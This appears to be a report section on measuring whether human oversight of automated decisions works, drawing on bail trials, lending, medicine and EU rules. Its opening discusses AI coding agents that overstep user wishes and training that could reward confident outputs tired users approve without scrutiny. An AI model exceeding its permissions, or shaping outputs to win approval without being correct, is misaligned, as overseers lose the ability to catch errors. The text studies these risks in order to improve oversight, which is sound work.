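Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this combination of roles is dangerous. Users have to prevent harm while getting their own work done, and after many requests they stop reading closely. If a developer counts each approval as a success, training can favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These outputs make careful review even harder, so the next round of approvals is a less reliable sign of correctness. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever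 approval doesn't match correctness.

The position paper cites evidence for parts of this argument but doesn't measure the whole loop. Developers have published figures on the first part, the approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

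A 97% approval rate may be reasonable if nearly all the commands are safe. It also covers only the requests that users still see. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. OpenAI similarly found that a sizable minority of its own staff let its coding agent run every command beginning with "python". The rise from 93% to 97% is weak evidence of growing carelessness, since the agent, its users and the mix of requests may all have changed.

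Anthropic also measured attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 testers hired for a coding study. It replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. The decline within sessions fits fatigue, though people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner. Even so, the result shows that an approval can be a poor label. A developer who trained the agent on these answers as if they were correct would have taught it that 910 dangerous commands were acceptable.

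Experience changes how people supervise as well as how much. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, that share passed 40% by 750 sessions, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. Growing trust is one possible reason. Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted by The Greek Courier, that the product requires approval of every action by default, so some users may have been changing a setting they never liked. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

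These figures support the claim that approvals are a poor measure of safety, but they don't show that training on approvals has made any agent's requests harder to scrutinise. Anthropic mentions accounts that allow it to use their data for training, but training on that data is different from rewarding an agent for each approval. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users tire. To test the effect of training, a developer could train two copies of an agent, one on raw approvals and one on approvals that experts had checked, then plant the same errors in both and compare which errors users catch in each.

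Anthropic has made automated review the default for many users. The system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. This result is a much better reason to reduce human review than a low rejection rate, because the researchers knew where the errors were.

In an earlier test, Anthropic ran the automated reviewer on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had overridden the agent by refusing the action, or a later check had flagged it. The test left out actions that neither the employee nor the later check caught, so the 17% doesn't measure how many of those the reviewer would catch.

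## How to learn the outcomes that overrides hide

Anthropic could count the dangerous commands its testers approved because it had planted them. A lender doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid, and a court doesn't know which jailed defendants would have returned for trial. Both can still learn a lot about these people, but the easiest methods tend to rely on the assumptions that are hardest to check.

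### Hiding the recommendation in some cases

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant must deposit money as bail or can go free on a signature. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In a trial there, Imai and colleagues showed the judge the recommendation in half the cases, chosen at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) explains how to evaluate such a trial and applies the method to interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

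The judge can err by releasing someone on a signature who is then arrested again, or by demanding bail from someone who would not have been arrested again if released. The court never sees the second kind of error, but the trial can still show whether the recommendation reduced the judge's errors. An invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group illustrates how.

| | Judge alone | Judge with the recommendation |
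|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature | 700 | 720 |
| Released and arrested again | 140 | 135 |
| Released and not arrested again | 560 | 585 |

The number of people who had to pay bail unnecessarily is:

unnecessary bail = defendants who would have stayed out of trouble if released − released defendants who did

Nobody knows the first number on the right, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. If it is 600, the judge demanded unnecessary bail from 40 people without the recommendation and 15 with it. If it is 800, the figures are 240 and 215. Either way, the judge demanded unnecessary bail from 25 fewer people with the recommendation. The judge also released 5 fewer people who went on to be arrested again, which makes 30 fewer errors in total.

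D'Amour shows that the same answer follows from two figures that many organisations already track, the number of cases they accept and the number of those that go wrong. When both kinds of error count equally:

change in errors = 2 × change in failures − change in acceptances

In the example, this is 2 × (−5) − 20 = −30.

In the real trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation about 6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the error rate didn't detectably change. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at choosing when to override it.

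The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so its results can only set limits on how well the tool would have performed. Combining the results from the two groups narrows those limits. Suppose the tool would release 800 of every 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the tool's recommendation, the judge released 640 of those 800, of whom 120 were arrested again and 520 weren't. With it, the judge released 660, of whom 100 were arrested again and 560 weren't. Because the groups are alike, each 800 should include at least 120 people who would be arrested again if released and at least 560 who wouldn't. That leaves 120 people whose outcomes are unknown, compared with 160 using only the first group or 140 using only the second.

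Despite the remaining uncertainty, the real tool would have required more unnecessary bail than the judge did. The data show that the judge's decisions were better if one unnecessary bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as one release that ends in an arrest. Below that ratio, the data don't show whether the judge or the tool was better. The same method can test software that wasn't part of the trial. Llama 3, an older open language model, was also harsher than the judge.

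The bail study by Angelova and colleagues found that the algorithm did better than most judges when compared at equal release rates. The Dane County comparison instead used the tool's own cutoffs, which were stricter than the judge's, so a tool that ranked defendants well could still do worse than the judge. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the trial also had only one judge.

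The method assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would mislead if, for example, the judge told a man that software had rated him dangerous and he behaved differently as a result. The method also counts bail as correct for anyone who would have been arrested after a release on a signature, even if the bail did nothing to prevent the arrest. The trial has a fairly small downside because, as D'Amour notes, a human expert still makes every decision. The judge decides half of the cases without the recommendation, but nobody knows whether the recommendation helps until someone runs the trial.

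### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

If courts assign cases to judges at random, the outcomes of people a lenient judge releases show what would have happened to some of the people a strict judge detains. The contraction technique of Lakkaraju and colleagues uses those outcomes to compare software with a strict judge.

Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return for trial. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return. To find out how software would do if it also released 70, an analyst starts with the lenient judge's 90, because the court knows whether each of them returned. The analyst then removes the 20 whom the software scores as riskiest and counts the failures among the remaining 70, say 9.

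| | Released, out of 100 | Failed to return |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 12 |
| Software, by contraction | 70 | 9 |

So the software seems to prevent three failures without detaining anyone extra. But this result depends partly on the lenient judge, who had already detained 10 people whom the software might have released. Suppose that, working alone, it would have released 4 of those 10 and instead detained another 4 of the 70, one of whom failed to return. It would then have 8 known failures, plus up to 4 more among the people released from the original 10, whose behaviour nobody saw. Its total would be between 8 and 12, and at worst it would only tie with the strict judge. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic.

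Contraction also cannot test the software at a release rate above 90%, because no judge in the example released a larger share of people. A gap of 9 against 12 in groups of 100 could easily be chance, so a real comparison needs far more cases.

*Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to studies of this kind, explains that experts often agree on most cases and differ systematically on close calls. The comparison is therefore most informative about cases where judges disagree. If every judge wrongly thinks people without a phone number will run away, even lenient judges won't release them, so the comparison can't reveal the mistake.

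The judge must also affect the outcome only through the decision. If the lenient judge reminds people of their court dates as well as releasing them, more of them return, and an analyst using contraction will attribute the effect of the reminders to the software. When many judges each hear few cases, a judge's measured leniency partly reflects chance in those same cases. *Leniency Designs* recommends an estimator that corrects for this.

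The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to be treated differently for the sake of the study. Courts often already assign judges at random to be fair. A lender could assign applications to reviewers at random too, but it could then no longer send the difficult ones to its most experienced reviewers.

### Checking a random sample

An organisation can also pick cases at random and find out the truth about them. Suppose it checks 300 agreed cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this would be:

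(1 − p)^300

If an organisation checks 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% error rate the chance of finding none is about 5%. When a check finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked. If one of the 300 cases is wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

An error rate limit of 1% still allows 100 errors among 10,000 decisions. The limit also applies only to the agreed cases as a whole. If 5% of them concern people over 80, the sample includes about 15 such people, and finding no errors in 15 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 18% in that group.

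Overridden cases need a sample of their own because they are usually rarer than agreed ones. When the organisation combines the two samples, it has to weight each by its real share of decisions. If 1% of 9,500 agreed decisions are wrong and 40% of 500 overrides are wrong, the overall error rate is about 3%. Averaging the two error rates without weighting them would give 20.5%.

Organisations that check only the disagreements can miss errors that both sides made. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) considers AI models that grade the notes other AI systems write about patients. It recommends that clinicians also review a random sample of agreements, and that reviewers not know the machine's verdict. In a mammography study it cites, wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

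A second opinion can also be wrong. In another study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same consultations, but their agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered was only slight to fair. If the checkers share the overseer's false belief, they will confirm it. For the doctor who overrode 100 biopsy recommendations, a useful check is to biopsy some of those patients rather than ask a colleague to look at the scans.

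Suppose the hospital picks 20 of those 100 patients at random and does the biopsies. Fifteen of the 100 have cancer, so the biopsies have a 97% chance of finding at least one case, and on average they find three. If only 1 of the 100 had cancer, as the doctor believes, they could never find more than one. A single round of 20 biopsies would probably correct a mistake that ten years of ordinary records had not, but about 17 patients would have a biopsy they didn't need.

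The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses sampling in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as a way to supervise systems that make too many decisions for people to review each one. It warns that sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors in unsampled cases go uncorrected. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

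### Recording the overseer's judgement first

Spanish police use software called VioGén to assess how likely domestic violence is in a given case. According to EDPS, outside auditors found that officers went along with what it recommended 95% of the time. The officers may have assessed nearly all the cases the same way themselves, or they may have deferred to the system. We can't tell which from the final decisions alone. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about medicine, where a treatment that matches a recommendation may be one the doctor would have chosen anyway.

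The remedy is to have overseers enter their own judgement before they see the machine's. Suppose they do this for 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Their first judgement matches the machine's in 800 cases, they switch to its answer in 150, and they override it in 50. The final agreement rate is 95%, but without the first judgements nobody would know about the 150 switches.

These switches are worth checking because when two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, exactly one is right. If the machine was right in 105 of the 150, deferring to it produced 60 more correct decisions than the overseers' first judgements would have. If the overseers were right in only 20 of their 50 overrides, overriding produced 10 fewer correct decisions than deferring would have. The first judgement doesn't reveal outcomes, so it has to be combined with a method that does, such as random checks.

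Yang and colleagues recommend distinguishing whether a recommendation entered the decision, what the doctor decided and what treatment the patient received. Hospital records tend to merge these steps. If a doctor orders a recommended biopsy and the patient refuses it, a record of treatments alone makes the refusal look like an override. A score in the database also doesn't prove that the doctor saw it before deciding.

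This method takes extra time on every case, and the EDPS suggests asking for a prior decision only where the task isn't urgent. It may also change the final decision. Some people will defend an answer they have already written down, so overrides could become more common. Others may enter anything just to see what the machine recommends. Either reaction makes the first judgements a less reliable guide to what overseers would do without a machine.

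### Planting cases with known answers

Airport security staff spend hours looking at X-ray images of harmless luggage, which makes it hard to stay alert. Threat Image Projection software adds a fictional weapon or other threat to some of these images at unpredictable moments. Staff learn immediately whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions.

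Planted errors supply the number missing from the reports of the managers who kept cutting review. Their reviewers found 30 errors a month in 1,000 decisions, which the managers took for the total. Suppose they now plant 40 wrong recommendations, and the reviewers catch 12, or 30%. Then:

real errors ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught = 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100

With only 40 tests, the true catch rate could be from about 18% to 45%, so there could be roughly 65 to 165 real errors. Even 65 is more than twice as many as the managers believed. The managers should also plant correct recommendations that look odd, or they could mistake reviewers who overrule everything for good ones.

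The calculation depends on planted errors being about as hard to spot as real ones. That is difficult to arrange because test writers can include only mistakes they know about. Using old cases with confirmed results has a subtler problem. A hospital could test its doctors on past scans with pathology results, but those scans come from patients whom a doctor decided to biopsy. A doctor who dismisses certain shadows would never be tested on the scans she dismissed, so she could get an excellent score.

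Two reviewers who work separately can provide a rough estimate of the total number of errors without any planted cases. If each finds 30 errors and 9 appear on both lists, the second reviewer found 30% of the errors the first one found. If the second reviewer also found about 30% of all errors, those 30 errors again suggest a total of 100. This assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If both overlook the same kind, the estimate will be too low.

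Tests that plant fake recommendations also need a safeguard that removes them before anyone acts on them. For example, a planted recommendation to refuse a loan must not reach a real applicant.

### Modelling the outcome of each decision

An analyst who can't change how people decide may still be able to estimate what would have happened by comparing similar cases that received different decisions. In the example of the infection alert that doctors overrode for 50 patients, the records might also include whether each patient looked well.

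| | Treated patients who fell ill | Untreated patients who fell ill |
|---|---|---|
| Looked well | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Looked sick | 19 of 80 (24%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 100 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

Overall, antibiotics seem to double the risk, but among patients who looked equally ill, they appear to make no difference or to help a little. More elaborate models make this comparison while adjusting for dozens of recorded facts at once.

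But records can omit facts that doctors acted on. Perhaps the 10 sick-looking patients whom doctors left untreated had a different, harmless cause of fever that nobody wrote down. Shen and colleagues note that such omissions are hard to rule out in their cardiac-arrest data, because doctors may rely on bedside observations that never enter the records. Statistical corrections clarify what an analyst has to assume, but they don't supply the missing recoveries needed to test the result.

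Modelling does force the analyst to say exactly which policies to compare. Yang and colleagues criticise studies that set "model-guided care" against "usual care" without saying whether doctors may change the recommendation or whether patients always receive the intended treatment. They define a separate expected outcome for each arrangement. The effect of overrides is then the difference between two of them:

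effect of overrides = expected outcome if doctors may change recommendations − expected outcome if they must follow them

The override rate alone can't supply this figure, since it doesn't show which patients the overrides affect.

### Randomising serious decisions

The most direct way to learn about refused cases is to accept some of them at random, as Monedo did when it granted loans without regard to its usual rules. Choosing at random who goes to jail or has a biopsy is much harder to defend, because a defendant can reasonably expect a judge to decide on the facts of his case, and a patient expects a doctor to do what seems best for her.

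A common reply is that randomisation can be confined to close cases, where the person deciding sees little difference between the options. For the lender that gains $100 from a repaid loan and loses $900 on a default, the expected loss from accepting an applicant is $1,000 times the risk of default, minus $100. Accepting someone with a 12% risk costs it $20 on average, while accepting someone with a 40% risk costs $300. In court, chance already affects close cases, because lenient and strict judges disagree about them and a defendant may get either. An open lottery would add little arbitrariness and would at least produce evidence.

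This reply works well for ordinary uncertainty but badly for self-confirming oversight. The doctor with the 100 overrides is confident that those patients' risk is far below her threshold for a biopsy. A lottery limited to cases near that threshold would therefore leave all of them out, and she wouldn't discover her error.

One solution is to treat a scan as a close case whenever the doctor and the system disagree about it. Both may be confident, but a hospital that doesn't know which is more reliable should be unsure. A small lottery among the disputed scans would then include the patients whose outcomes the hospital needs to learn. It would miss mistakes that the doctor and the system share, so the hospital would also need to check a few cases where they agree.

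A court should use the lottery only to release people, because detaining people whom a judge would have released would harm them and reveal nothing. A patient, who bears the risk of an extra biopsy, can agree to it after hearing the reasons. A defendant would presumably be glad to be released, but the people he might harm have no say, which is a strong reason for courts to start with the methods that leave every decision to a judge.

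### Experiments that change the overseer

A trial can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In the Dane County trial, the judge saw the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu suggest that someone who wants to treat all defendants consistently might ignore a tool that is missing half the time, but might rely on it much more if it were always available.

In their simplest model, the chance that a judge follows a recommendation she initially disagrees with rises with the share of cases in which she sees one. Suppose that for 30 of every 100 defendants, the tool recommends bail where the judge would have chosen release, and that it never recommends the opposite change. Suppose also that:

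chance of following = 0.2 + 0.4 × share of cases with a recommendation

If the judge sees the tool's recommendations in half of her cases, she follows 40% of the ones she disagrees with, and showing them to her leads to bail for 12 more defendants per 100. If she sees a recommendation in every case, she follows 60% of the ones she disagrees with, and 18 more defendants per 100 get bail. A trial that showed her recommendations in only half of her cases would therefore have underestimated the effect of adopting the tool by a third.

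A judge who can deal with only so many warnings may also respond less to each one as their number grows, in which case a trial that shows half of them will overestimate the effect of full use. A judge who sees the tool make mistakes may start to ignore it, so the result depends on which version of the tool the researchers test. Raji and Liu note that she can react this way only if she sees outcomes, and bail judges often can't.

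They proved that such reactions break the usual assumption that showing a recommendation in one case doesn't affect the decision in another. To see how much this could matter, they used the real Dane County cases to simulate judges who reacted in these ways. Changing how the simulated judges shared out the recommendations altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men.

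These results are about imaginary judges, so they show that the problem could be large, but not that the real judge behaved this way. The researchers who ran the trial looked for spillovers between cases and found no statistically significant ones. Raji and Liu reply that the test only rearranged the order in which the judge saw recommendations, so it couldn't detect a reaction to the overall share of cases with recommendations, which was one half in every arrangement.

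A better design would show some judges every recommendation and others none. It needs many judges, because differences between a few judges could easily hide the tool's effect. Planting errors to test reviewers can also affect the results, since reviewers who know that some cases are tests may look more carefully at all of them. If they do, the measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue, and a company that runs them for a month and then stops will overestimate how much its reviewers catch.

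### What the rules demand

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and override individual outputs. Article 15, which covers accuracy, also addresses feedback loops. If a system keeps learning after its release, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. Both articles apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

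The biopsy system could satisfy both articles even if the doctor overseeing it remained wrong for years. She can override every flag, and the rule on feedback loops doesn't apply because the software never learns. The loop operates through her beliefs instead, and neither article requires a hospital to find out how often her overrides are right.

The EDPS paper says that the design of oversight must be based on empirical evidence, and it calls for regular outside audits of how much people rely on the machine's output. It also recommends random samples, first judgements and planted cases. But the paper is guidance on good practice and says explicitly that it does not interpret the law.

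Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. In his view, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the official who made the final decision.

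He would still let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to write a report justifying why it should use an algorithm at all and showing evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the report.

Other researchers have put more effort into improving oversight. Sterz and colleagues, whose work EDPS summarises, argue that oversight can be effective if overseers have the means to intervene, relevant information, real freedom to disagree and the right intentions. Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, for example by rotating them, involving several people in a decision and publishing tests of how well they perform. They all accept much of Green's diagnosis and differ from him mainly in how much they expect better conditions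 to achieve.

The conditions they list don't guarantee that an overseer learns from her mistakes. The doctor with the 100 overrides can intervene, sees the whole scan, answers to nobody and wants to help her patients, but she still lacks one thing, the results. However, Green's pessimism rests on research that may understate what people can do. Participants learned the correct answers in few of the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, and poor performance without feedback doesn't show how well people would oversee a machine if they regularly saw their mistakes.

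More feedback may not be enough to improve staff's decisions when their employer has other priorities. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. In Poland, some job centre managers discouraged or forbade staff from overriding a system that sorted unemployed people into categories. Random checks could show that such overrides would have been right, but staff would also need permission to make them.

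Of these texts, only Green's proposal would make evidence about human oversight a condition of using an algorithm, and it is not law. It does not specify what evidence would count. An agency might submit results from a trial in which officials sometimes worked without the recommendation, or from a few hundred blinded checks and some planted errors. The agency would have to repeat these tests after adopting the algorithm, because officials who check carefully during a short trial may stop once the system seems reliable.
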